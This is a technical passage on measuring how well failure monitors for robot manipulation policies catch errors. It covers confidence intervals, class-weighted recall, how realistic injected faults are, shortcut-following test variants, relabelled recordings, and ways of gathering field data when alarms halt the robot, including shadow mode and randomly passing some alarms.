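The evaluator then counts, for each class, the failed runs on which the monitor raised an alarm. These counts are often small, so each recall needs an interval. The Wilson interval, which Joy uses for success rates, works well for small samples and for results near 0 or 100%. For k detections in n failures, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

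The detector that Santhosh and colleagues trained with generated clips gave these results on real recordings. The intervals follow from the formula.

| Failure class | Detected | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reel slips during pickup | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |
| Arm drops reel during handover | 10 of 10 | 72 to 100% |
| Gripper misses reel | 11 of 14 | 52 to 92% |
| All classes | 33 of 36 | 78 to 97% |

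For a class with a true recall near 60%, it takes about 92 failed runs to narrow the interval to 10 points either side.

The formula assumes independent runs, but a simulator can easily violate that assumption. When Joy moved the target out of reach, all five repeats at each severity ended with the same placement error because the planner, starting positions and physics were deterministic, so the five runs gave no more information than one. The evaluator should vary the object positions, the lighting and the moment of injection, and count only runs that differ.

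An average over anomaly classes can hide a class that the monitor fails to detect. Zhou and colleagues used a prompt adapted from Sentinel to have GPT-5 watch the video and score the robot's behaviour once per second. Its AUROC was 0.91 for the open gripper, 0.89 for slippage and 0.49, no better than guessing, for the wrong compartment. The published average is 0.85, but the unweighted average of the three classes is 0.77. The published figure matches an average weighted by the number of tasks, since the open gripper and slippage each occur in ten tasks and the wrong compartment occurs in only three placements.

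### From class recalls to field recall

Field recall depends on the share of failures that belong to each class. Write wₖ for the share of field failures in class k and rₖ for the monitor's recall on that class. Every failure belongs to exactly one class, so the chance of an alarm on a randomly chosen failure is

R = Σ P(class k, given a failure) × P(alarm, given a failure of class k) = Σ wₖ rₖ.

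Suppose that the operator of the example fleet is considering a different monitor. In injection tests, it detects 95% of drops, 60% of misplaced objects and 30% of wrong objects. In equal shares, these average 0.62. If the fleet's failures are 20% drops, 20% misplaced objects and 60% wrong objects, the estimate is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.49.

Of the fleet's 100 failures, the monitor would catch 49 instead of the 62 that the plain average suggests.

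Changing the share of each anomaly class can change which of two monitors scores higher. In the averages published by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 has an AUROC of 0.85 and the monitor of Xu and colleagues has 0.72. If wrong compartments made up 60% of the anomalies and the other two classes 20% each, GPT-5 would score about 0.66 and the monitor of Xu and colleagues 0.68. The monitor that Zhou and colleagues designed would score 0.95. Averaging AUROC this way is exact only if every class uses the same normal moments for comparison.

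Some field failures will belong to no class on the list. Suppose these make up 20% of all failures, and the other 80% divide among the three classes as before. Detected failures from the listed classes then make up 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.39 of all failures. The monitor may also catch anywhere from none to all of the remaining 0.20, so its recall lies between 0.39 and 0.59. More injections from the same list cannot narrow this range, because they do not test the unlisted failures. Santhosh and colleagues recorded one such failure in their own test session, a reel dropped in transit, and excluded it because it fell outside their failure classes.

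The shares have to come from somewhere, and failures that the monitor has already caught are a tempting source. In the example, it would catch 19 drops, 12 misplaced objects and 18 wrong objects. If the operator takes these 49 as typical, drops appear to make up 39% of failures instead of 20%, and the estimated recall rises from 0.49 to 0.63. The operator can correct for this by dividing each count by the class recall:

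19/0.95 + 12/0.60 + 18/0.30 = 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 failures.

Detecting 49 of an estimated 100 failures again gives a recall of 0.49. This estimate is valid only if the recall for each class is the same in deployment, and it cannot account for failures in a class that the monitor never detects. It is also unstable for classes with low recall, since each detected wrong-object failure counts as more than three failures.

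The same shares help the evaluator decide how many failed runs to test in each class. If the shares are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is √( Σ wₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ ), where nₖ is the number of failed runs tested in class k. With 50 failed runs in each class, the 95% interval is 0.49 plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Dividing the same 150 runs into 16 drops, 35 misplaced objects and 99 wrong objects reduces the margin to about 7 points.

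Severity needs to be weighted in the same way as fault class. If the test uses mostly fast slips and the field has mostly slow ones, the measured recall for slips is wrong for the field, and weighting by class won't correct it. The evaluator can weight fast and slow slips separately, provided that field records distinguish them.

### How far injected faults resemble natural ones

Reweighting corrects the mix of classes but assumes that the monitor detects an injected drop as often as a natural one. This is the method's weakest assumption. Software engineers have studied a similar assumption for decades, because they often judge a test suite by planting small errors in a program and counting how many the tests catch. They call the altered programs mutants.

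The evidence on whether mutants can stand in for real faults is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews several comparisons. The earliest found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors, and later work found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. But Patterson and colleagues, who studied methods for deciding which tests to run first, concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid in many settings but warns that the standard ones may contain too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few mistakes in algorithms or data structures.

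Injected faults may also be too easy to detect. *PyResBugs* (2025) points out that developers fix the faults their tests reveal, so those faults typically do not represent the ones left in released software. Similarly, engineers who see a robot drop cups in the laboratory improve its grip before they ship it, so the drops that remain in the field are more likely to have unusual causes. The engineers also probably tuned the monitor on the drops they had seen.

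An injected fault can look realistic and still be unrepresentative. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) lists what makes an injected software fault representative: the change itself, its location, the conditions that activate it, the context and the resulting behaviour. Setting friction to zero reproduces the behaviour of a slip, because the object falls, but not the conditions that activate it. A natural slip may depend on a wet surface, a heavy object or a fast turn, each of which could give the monitor some advance warning that the injected slip doesn't provide.

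Software researchers often use coupling to test whether injected faults resemble real ones. A mutant is coupled to a real fault if the tests that reveal the mutant also reveal the fault. *IBIR* (2020) used bug reports to choose where and what to inject, then checked the result by measuring coupling. A robot evaluator could design injections from incident reports in the same way. There is less evidence for learned systems. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of whether mutants of deep-learning programs represent real faults. Real deep-learning faults are also hard to study. In earlier work, researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections.

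Pacaud and colleagues compared their constructed failures with natural ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failed episodes from each by hand, and found a similar mix of failure types. This supports their choice of failure types and the proportion of each for that policy in that simulator. It doesn't show that a monitor would respond similarly to constructed and natural failures of the same type.

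A small set of natural failures can test whether recall on injected faults carries over to natural ones. If a monitor detects 90 of 100 injected drops but only 12 of 20 natural ones, the 95% confidence interval for recall on natural drops is 39 to 78%, which excludes 90%. The evaluator should then use the natural figure for drops, even though its interval is wide. If the monitor instead detects 17 of the 20, the interval is 64 to 95%, which is compatible with a recall of 90% but also with one of 70%.

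### When the monitor detects the injection

An injected fault can leave a trace that no natural failure has, and a monitor may respond to that trace instead of the failure. Pacaud and colleagues replace the final image of a real recording with a copy of the first. A detector could recognise such examples by comparing pixels, but a robot that really achieves nothing for a minute will never produce two identical photographs. Timing can be a trace too. If every injected fault occurs at the grasp, a detector that raises an alarm at every grasp will seem to respond quickly.

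An unfamiliar movement is a subtler trace. In Zhou and colleagues' wrong-compartment anomaly, the arm moves towards places that never appear as destinations in the training data, so a monitor can flag the movement as unfamiliar without knowing the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues added those destinations to the training data as legitimate tasks, the AUROC of Xu and colleagues' monitor fell from 0.66 to about 0.5. The AUROC of Zhou and colleagues' own monitor, which receives the task's identity as an input, barely fell, but that of a version without this input fell to about 0.6. Detection is also harder for a warehouse robot that has legitimately used every shelf, because no shelf is an unfamiliar destination.

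Pacaud and colleagues trained their detector on different mixtures of examples. Training only on edited real recordings raised its accuracy on other edited recordings from 0.69 to 0.87, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.69 on a set from another robot, in which people had labelled the outcome of each step the policy attempted. (Both figures also include tests of written plans.) The same explanation fits, since the detector may have learned the marks of the editing, but the new robot and cameras could equally explain the drop. Training on simulated and edited failures together raised accuracy on that robot to 0.83, so constructed failures can be useful when they come from more than one method.

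A sham injection can help separate these explanations. The evaluator runs the whole injection procedure but leaves the task unharmed, for example by changing friction too little to matter, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning, or replacing the final image with another photograph of the same finished scene. If the monitor raises an alarm on many of these, it is responding to the procedure. For edited instructions, the evaluator can also give a simple classifier the text without the images. If the classifier predicts the label better than chance, the wording alone reveals information about the label. If the monitor learns from injected failures, the test should use a different injection method from the one used in training. For example, a monitor trained with zero friction could be tested with oiled objects.

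Santhosh and colleagues took some of these precautions. All the generated clips they selected for the industrial detector showed failures, so the detector could have learned to associate the flaws of generated video with failure. The test recordings were real, so it could not rely on those flaws there. It found 33 of the 36 failures and raised alarms on none of the 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained only on real recordings found 28 of the failures and raised alarms on 5 of the clean episodes. The recall intervals, 78 to 97% and 62 to 88%, overlap, so the gain in recall is uncertain. In a second experiment on three other tasks, they also generated clips from the successful run's own motion. These clips have the flaws of generated video but not the motion of a failure, so they are a form of sham injection.

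## Simulated tasks in which the shortcut and the instruction diverge

Even without an injected fault, a robot can fail by smoothly completing the wrong task. To provoke this kind of failure, evaluators build proxy-task variants, which are test tasks altered so that following the instruction and following a familiar shortcut lead to different outcomes. For example, if a robot has only ever picked up the soup in a certain scene, evaluators can tell it to pick up the milk there to see whether the instruction affects what it does.

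### Why a robot completes the wrong task smoothly

Training data often make the instruction redundant. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, point out that people usually collect demonstrations for only a few of the tasks possible in a scene, so the camera image alone predicts what to do. They describe the choice of an action a, given an observation o and an instruction l, as

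P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o).

The first factor is how often the action occurs with that view, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If every training image of a scene comes with the same instruction, the second factor is never needed to correct the first, so training does little to teach the policy the second factor.

Fang and colleagues tested whether three policies use their instructions by removing the instructions from the LIBERO tasks. Average success fell from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 97% to 52% for π0.5 and from 94% to 19% for π0. In one group of tasks, where the scene never changes and only the instruction distinguishes one task from another, no policy succeeded in more than about 10% of runs without the instruction. A high score on the other LIBERO tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its instruction.

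Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives different, feasible instructions. It has 50 tasks, with 50 runs of each. Some instructions name an object that was previously background, some name a different or entirely new object, and some require a longer sequence of steps. They recorded how often each policy completed the instructed task and how often it completed the scene's original task instead.

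| Policy | Instructed task completed | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Inability to do the tasks explains only part of this. Removing the usual object from the scenes in one group of tasks raised average success on the same instructions from 20% to 40% for the first three policies.

The same thing happened on a real robot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one each for the left and right cups. When told to pick up the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle cup in 15 of 20 trials and picked it up in all 15.

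Some policies take the opposite shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they kept the scene and asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the same place as before. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but went to where the requested object had stood in training. When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the requested object and another, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place, and π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs.

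The two studies' results for π0.5 seem to conflict. In one, it mostly completed the scene's original task, and in the other, it mostly went to where the requested object had been in training. Both results can be true if the usual object now occupies that position, because a robot that goes there in response to the instruction will pick up the usual object and complete the original task. To distinguish the two shortcuts, an evaluator has to place the usual object away from the requested object's training position.

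π0.5 does locate the moved object to some extent. In its network, attention from the object's name shifts to the object's new position, even in cases where the arm goes to the old one. Zhang and colleagues then blocked the part of the network that plans actions from reading the instruction directly, so that the instruction could reach it only through the image features. By a stricter count, the number of runs that reached the moved object rose from 29 to 64 out of 200. In the original scenes, the same change still left 199 successful reaches out of 200, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. A monitor that only checks whether the policy attends to the named object would probably miss these failures too.

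### Whether monitors stay silent

A monitor that detects erratic motion or unfamiliar internal features might raise no alarm when a robot smoothly performs the wrong task. This is still a hypothesis, and existing tests give it mixed support. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL has this limit and can also miss a robot that confidently stops, but they did not measure how often it misses either failure. Agia also cautions that the two kinds of failure Sentinel is designed to detect may not be the only ones.

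Lee and Har (2026) ran the closest test in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They ran π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of LIBERO from which Zhang and colleagues took their object swaps, 500 times in each of 12 task groups. They compared five monitors. Two measured how unfamiliar the policy's features were, and two how much its sampled actions varied. The fifth, their own, made small random changes to the policy's weights and measured how much the resulting plans disagreed. The results differed greatly between two kinds of relocation.

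| Monitor | AUROC, spatial tasks | AUROC, object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar features | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Learned novelty score | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of sampled motions | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Disagreement after weight changes | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The object tasks support the hypothesis. An AUROC of 0.37 means that successful runs usually looked less familiar than failed ones, as one would expect if the failed runs followed the training path to the old place while the successful runs took a new path to the moved object. But Lee and Har did not label the failures by type, so this explanation is a guess. Four of the five monitors had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 on these tasks, so their recall was about equal to their false-alarm rate. The published figures do not show whether those monitors raised alarms on most runs or only a few.

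In one failed run on the spatial tasks, the robot grasped the bowl and put it down where the plate had stood in training. The score from Lee and Har's monitor crossed its threshold before the robot made the mistake, so a policy can follow a memorised path and still show signs of uncertainty that a monitor can detect.

Lee and Har did not test changed instructions. Seligmann and colleagues' toy-mixer task did require the robot to follow one, and VLA-FAIL had an AUCPR of 0.97 there with X-VLA and 0.79 with π0.5. Those figures cover every kind of failure on the task, so they do not show how many wrong-cup runs the monitor caught. Zhou and colleagues' wrong-compartment test gives the clearest support, because one monitor's AUROC fell to about 0.5 when the wrong compartments were familiar destinations.

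### Building a variant and reading its labels

Suppose a policy reliably puts the soup in a basket in a simulated scene that also contains a carton of milk. The evaluator keeps the scene and changes the instruction to "put the milk in the basket". The simulator records the position of every object, so the evaluator can read two labels at the end of each run. "Instruction met" is true if the milk is in the basket, and "familiar task done" is true if the soup is. The monitor receives the new instruction and its usual inputs, but not the object positions. The simulator can also record when the gripper first lifts the soup, which gives a failure onset without manual labeling.

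The policy must be able to handle the milk, or the test will measure manipulation skill instead of whether the policy follows the instruction. The evaluator can check this by removing the soup and running the new instruction, much as Fang and colleagues did. Object positions also matter. In two of the five tasks Zhang and colleagues used, the moved object stood where another task's object had stood in training, so a robot could reach it by following a shortcut. Excluding those cases reduced the count for π0.5 from 42 reaches to 29.

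Each run then has one of four outcomes.

| Instruction met | Familiar task done | What the robot did | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Put only the milk in the basket | No alarm |
| No | Yes | Put only the soup in the basket | Alarm |
| No | No | Dropped something, stalled or wandered | Alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Put both in the basket | Depends on the written definition |

The run with only the soup in the basket tests whether the monitor can detect a robot that competently performs the wrong task. The monitor should also raise an alarm for a dropped carton or a stalled arm, but it can detect those without using the instruction. When both objects end up in the basket, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring unrequested actions. Fang and colleagues encountered a similar case with a real robot that they had trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for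 only the apple, the robot often added the banana. A check that looked only for the apple would count those runs as successes.

The evaluator should report recall on the soup-only runs separately. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which the robot completes neither the instructed task nor the familiar one, but only 10% of those in which it completes the familiar task. If no run completes both tasks, the LIBERO-CF averages for π0.5 give about 13 runs that complete the instructed task, 61 that complete the familiar task and 26 that complete neither out of every 100. The monitor's overall recall is then 34%. For π0, the numbers are about 10, 45 and 45, and the overall recall is 50%. The monitor's recall on each kind of failure is the same for both models, but its overall recall is higher for π0 because π0 fails at both tasks more often.

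Estimating the false-alarm rate requires successful runs under the new instruction, which can be scarce. At its average success rate on LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in about four runs in a thousand. Runs with the original instruction are easy to collect, but if they were used as the successes, a monitor that raises an alarm at any unfamiliar pairing of scene and instruction would score very well. Removing the usual object can produce more successes under the new instruction. In Fang and colleagues' test, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 24% to 54%. All runs should also last the same number of steps, so that a monitor cannot use run length to distinguish failures from successes.

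### Attaching a new instruction to an old recording

An easier method needs no new runs. The evaluator pairs a recording of a successful run with a different instruction, so that the robot appears to have disobeyed. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi et al., 2025) built test sets this way from existing demonstrations. In the simulated set, the wrong instruction came from the same category of task, so a recording of a robot lifting a red block might be paired with an instruction to lift the blue one. Half of the examples kept their original instructions.

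Their detector, also called I-FailSense, builds on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and reads frames from the whole recording as a single image. They first fine-tuned the model on matched and mismatched examples, then attached small classifiers to three of its layers and combined the classifiers' votes with the model's own answer. The published recall treats success as the positive class, so it measures the share of successes the detector recognised. The counts below, derived from the published rates, show how many mismatches each model caught. The simulated results use one camera and the real-robot results use two.

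| Detector | Test recordings | Mismatches caught | Matching recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | Simulated | 84 of 97 (87%) | 6 of 106 (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Simulated | 40 of 97 (41%) | 8 of 106 (8%) |
| GPT-4o | Simulated | 91 of 97 (94%) | 80 of 106 (75%) |
| I-FailSense, trained only in simulation | Real | 127 of 138 (92%) | 94 of 138 (68%) |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on real data | Real | 109 of 138 (79%) | 42 of 138 (30%) |
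| Qwen2.5-VL | Real | 125 of 138 (91%) | 55 of 138 (40%) |

GPT-4o caught the most mismatches in simulation, but only because it called most recordings failures. I-FailSense did much better there, but after training only in simulation it flagged two thirds of the correct real recordings. It also detected 89% of 400 simulated failures from a different benchmark, mostly control errors such as incomplete grasps and incorrect rotations, compared with 70% for the best model trained on that benchmark. Its false alarms on real recordings cast doubt on this result, because the test contained no successes and a detector that called everything a failure would have scored 100%.

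Detectors can also find wrong instructions by comparing recordings with one another. In *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) attached wrong instructions to 30% of their recordings. For each recording, their method uses the instructions on the 30 most similar recordings and the average recording for each task, based on data from two cameras and the robot's joints. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on LIBERO's long tasks and 0.999 on real recordings of a robot moving bottles and mugs.

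This result would probably not carry over to a robot that disobeys. In simulation, Holk and colleagues chose the wrong instructions using the same video features that their method compares, and they acknowledge that this helped it propose the right corrections. The method also assumes that most labels are correct. If a robot picks up the soup every time someone asks for milk, all the recordings labelled "milk" look alike, and the method may not flag any of them.

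Relabelled recordings can test only monitors that use the instruction. If every recording appears once with the right instruction and once with a wrong one, a monitor that does not use the instruction gives both copies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well it would detect a real disobedient run. Relabelling can also overstate the performance of a monitor that uses the policy's plans. When the evaluator gives the policy the new instruction and replays the old images, the policy may plan to pick up the blue block while the recorded arm moves to the red one. The monitor can detect this conflict, which is absent when the policy itself ignores the instruction.

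Recordings of a robot obeying its original instruction also lack the hesitation that a changed instruction can cause. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 a changed instruction, its grasps were spread around both the requested object and the usual one. A changed instruction may still be true of the recording. A robot that places a bottle in a box has also picked up the bottle, so attaching "pick up the bottle" does not clearly create a failure.

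Relabelling is still a good way to screen vision-language models with little effort. Grislain and colleagues made 6,000 training examples and 276 test examples from real demonstrations without moving a robot, whereas LIBERO-CF requires 2,500 new runs for each policy. A model that cannot distinguish a red block from a blue one in a relabelled recording is unlikely to do so in a live run. Final recall figures should come from new runs in which the policy received the changed instruction.

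### False successes that the joints barely reveal

A robot can also follow its instruction but get the result slightly wrong without detecting the error, as when a peg looks seated but is not. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied such false successes in two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot: passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket.

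A scripted controller moved the arms. Bedi varied the object's friction, its position (by up to 1.5 cm for the cube and 0.5 cm for the peg) and its angle (by up to 15 degrees for the cube and 5 degrees for the peg), and the simulated physics determined which runs failed. Each run had one label from the robot's own check, which used only data from its joints, and one for the true outcome, based on the object's position in the simulator. For each task, Bedi kept 500 runs that the robot's check had passed. Of these, 238 cube runs (47.6%) and 159 peg runs (31.8%) had actually failed. These rates depend on the size of the disturbances and on a deliberately simple check, so they are not estimates for working robots.

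Bedi then trained detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 summary statistics on the arm's joint speeds over the whole run. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the final camera image. The counts below were calculated from the published rates on 150 test runs of each task.

| Task | Detector | False successes found | True successes flagged |
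|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Joint data | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 (3%) |
| Cube | Vision | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Peg | Joint data | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 (19%) |
| Peg | Vision | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 (1%) |

On the peg task, the 95% intervals are 50 to 77% for joint data and 83 to 98% for vision, so vision's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in false alarms matters even more when failures are rare. If only 1% of the runs that passed the robot's check were false successes, about 3% of the joint-data detector's alarms on this task would be correct, compared with about half of the vision detector's.

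Bedi warns that the joint-data figures are optimistic because the simulator has no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average joint-speed measure was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The 0.001 difference was about as large as the spread within each group, so this measure alone was informative. If sensor noise added a spread of 0.01, the difference would be only a tenth of the spread, and the measure's AUROC would fall from about 0.76 to 0.53, assuming normally distributed values. The difference in the next 100 steps was larger, at about 0.007, so it might still be detectable despite the noise.

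The scripted controller is another reason for caution, because it steers towards the true position of the peg. The arm's path therefore reveals how far the peg has moved, which is related to whether the insertion will work. The path might not reveal this under a learned policy. Bedi attributes the cube result to a change in the weight the arm carries, but that cannot explain a difference in the first 100 steps if the arm has not yet lifted the cube. The cube's starting position may also have affected the arm's path.

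Both detectors also work only after a run ends, because they need the whole run or its final image, and both were trained on labelled false successes from the same task. A live monitor without such examples would probably do worse. Bedi suggests next shifting the object relative to the gripper without disturbing the arm, which would produce failures that do not show up in the joint readings.

### Using recall on these variants

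An evaluator can use these variants to compare monitors, provided that all the monitors are tested on the same runs. If one monitor catches 40 of 60 familiar-task runs and another catches 10, with similar false-alarm rates, the first is better at detecting this failure for this policy. The ranking may change with another policy, because policies take different shortcuts. The results also show the operator which failures each monitor misses. For example, a monitor might catch a robot that reaches for where an object used to be, but miss one that picks up the wrong object after the instruction changes. The operator could then add a monitor that takes the instruction as input, or have a person check any task that differs from the usual one in that scene.

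Recall on the variants does not give recall in the field, because the evaluator chose how often the instruction and the shortcut would conflict. The operator would also need to know what share of the fleet's failures shortcuts cause, which is hard to guess. Fang and colleagues tested the same robot in several scenes, each with the same imbalance of 20 demonstrations to one. Given the less familiar instructions, the robot went for the wrong object in 15 of 20 trials with identical cups, but in one of 20 with three different drinks cans. The operator can count how often the fleet receives an instruction that differs from a scene's usual task, but needs labelled episodes to learn how often the robot disobeys it. With both figures, the operator can include shortcut failures as a class in the weighted sum used for injected faults, and a set of real trials can help correct for differences between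 the simulator and the field.

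## Collecting field data when an alarm stops the robot

An evaluator needs field episodes with known outcomes to learn how common each kind of failure is, or whether recall measured in the laboratory holds for natural failures. A fleet produces plenty of episodes, but the ones an alarm halts have no usable outcome.

### How halting distorts the log

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. In the example fleet, the 9,425 silent episodes cannot represent the 575 halted ones, because the monitor halted the episodes that looked more likely to fail.

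If a monitor always halts the robot when it raises an alarm, its precision across the fleet could be anything from 0 to 100%, and more data of the same kind doesn't narrow that range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that inform decisions such as bail and credit. If nothing is known about how cases were selected, they obtain a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. To get a single estimate, they assume that cases with the same recorded features have the same chance of a bad outcome whether or not anyone observes it, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A monitor that always halts the robot violates the second assumption, because the outcomes it prevents have no chance of being observed.

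A log can also lead to an exact but wrong estimate. Suppose a person responds to each alarm and rescues 60 of the 80 episodes that would have failed, and the log records those 60 as successes. Another operator's log might record every halted task as a failure because the task was not finished. The table assumes that the 20 missed failures are known.

| What the log records for the 575 alarmed episodes | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
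|---|---|---|
| The outcome if left alone (80 failures) | 14% | 80% |
| The outcome after 60 rescues (20 failures) | 3% | 50% |
| A failure for every halted task (575 failures) | 100% | 97% |

Hospitals have the same difficulty when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and the pressure holds, the prediction looks wrong. In simulations from *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 biased measured recall by about 40% and measured precision by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

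Ansari and colleagues correct for this by adding the prevented failures back. If 1.0% of the fleet's episodes failed before the monitor was in use and 0.4% fail now, the monitor has prevented 60 failures per 10,000 episodes. Adding these to the 20 failures observed among the alarmed episodes gives 80 out of 575 again. However, if the fleet got a better gripper in the same month as the monitor, the 60 would include failures that the gripper prevented. Ansari and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that nothing else changes in a hospital, so they estimate the effect of the treatment separately, which requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

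### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the monitor records its alarms but nobody acts on them, so every episode with an alarm runs to its natural end. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose shadow mode for mass-produced cars, as a way to select driving data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a similar hospital trial, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so the researchers could compute precision and recall from the actual stays.

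For the example fleet, shadow mode would give all 575 outcomes and a precision of 14% (95% interval 11 to 17%), but it would let all 80 failures happen. It would still not give the recall. Checking only the alarmed episodes would make recall look perfect, an error known as verification bias.

The result applies to normal operation only if the work is similar and nobody reacts to the alarms during the trial, so the operator's screen should hide them. If a supervisor stops the robot for another reason, it is also impossible to see how the episode would have ended, and the log should mark the outcome as unknown.

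A shadow period also has to be long enough for the monitor to raise alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow period for a monitor of a software agent. On the first day, a rule meant to catch fabricated text flagged a star-rating field that was legitimately repetitive. The developers fixed the rule, which would otherwise have raised the same false alarm every day. The monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days, so the trial gave no estimate of the corrected monitor's precision.

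Shadow mode is unsuitable where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive. Even in low-risk work, the robot's force limits, collision stops and emergency button should stay active. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires that local safety protection keep working when central monitoring fails.

### Letting a random share of alarms pass

An operator who cannot ignore every alarm may be able to ignore a few. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains how the payments company Stripe does this with suspected fraud. Stripe blocks payments whose fraud score exceeds a threshold, but it cannot tell whether a blocked payment was really fraudulent. So it lets a small random share of these payments through and waits for complaints from cardholders. In Manapat's made-up example, Stripe lets through 5% of 100,000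 suspicious payments, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the precision is 80%.

Suppose all 575 of the fleet's alarms concern low-hazard tasks, such as sorting plastic cups, and the operator lets the robot continue after 10% of them. The operator then observes about 58 outcomes, of which about 8 are failures. The estimated precision is 8/58, or 14%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 7 to 25%. Multiplying the 8 failures by ten gives an estimate of 80 true alarms among the 575.

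The interval is wide, but only about 8 preventable failures happened, compared with 80 in shadow mode. Narrowing it to about 5 points on either side would take about 184 outcomes. At a pass rate of 10%, the fleet would need about 32,000 episodes to collect that many, and about 26 of those episodes would fail after an ignored alarm.

Manapat can also calculate recall, because fraud that the model misses eventually produces complaints too. In the same example, the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, a recall of 89%. A robot operator usually has no such reports for episodes without an alarm, so letting the robot continue after an alarm allows the operator to estimate only precision.

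The draw must be random, and nobody may intervene in the episodes it allows to continue. If a worker chooses which alarms to ignore, the ignored ones will probably be those that look harmless, and the estimated precision will be too low. The software should draw once per episode, since a monitor may raise several alarms in one episode. Manapat describes a similar problem with fraudsters who retry a card ten times, and recommends passing or blocking the whole payment session. If a jammed drawer causes alarms in twenty consecutive episodes, those episodes aren't independent, and the interval above is too narrow.

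The pass rate can vary between alarms, as long as the log records it. An alarm that passed with probability π then counts as 1/π alarms. Stripe passes fewer of the payments with very high scores, because those are the most likely to cost money, but this can make the estimate unstable. In Stripe's rolling 90-day estimates, single payments with very large weights caused sudden jumps. Similarly, if a robot operator passes most alarms with probability 20% and the highest-scoring ones with probability 2%, one failure in the high-scoring group counts as 50, compared with 5 in the rest.

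Hazard should determine when the robot may continue after an alarm, and after some alarms it should always stop. Suppose that 75 of the 575 alarms occur near people or fragile goods, and the operator lets the robot continue after 10% of the other 500. If the robot fails in 7 of those 50 cases, about 70 of the 500 low-hazard alarms are correct. The 75 high-hazard alarms could all be correct or all be false, so the overall precision is between 12% and 25% before allowing for sampling error. The operator should report 14% as the precision on low-hazard alarms only.

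Experts could watch those 75 recordings up to the alarm and estimate the chance of failure. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates for 1,429 of 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. These patients' chance of recovery could no longer be observed, mostly because doctors had withdrawn treatment or another condition had intervened. Three to five experts assessed each patient. The paper treated their estimates as imperfect evidence and reported them separately from observed outcomes, which would be sensible for robots too.

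### Replaying the moment of the alarm in simulation

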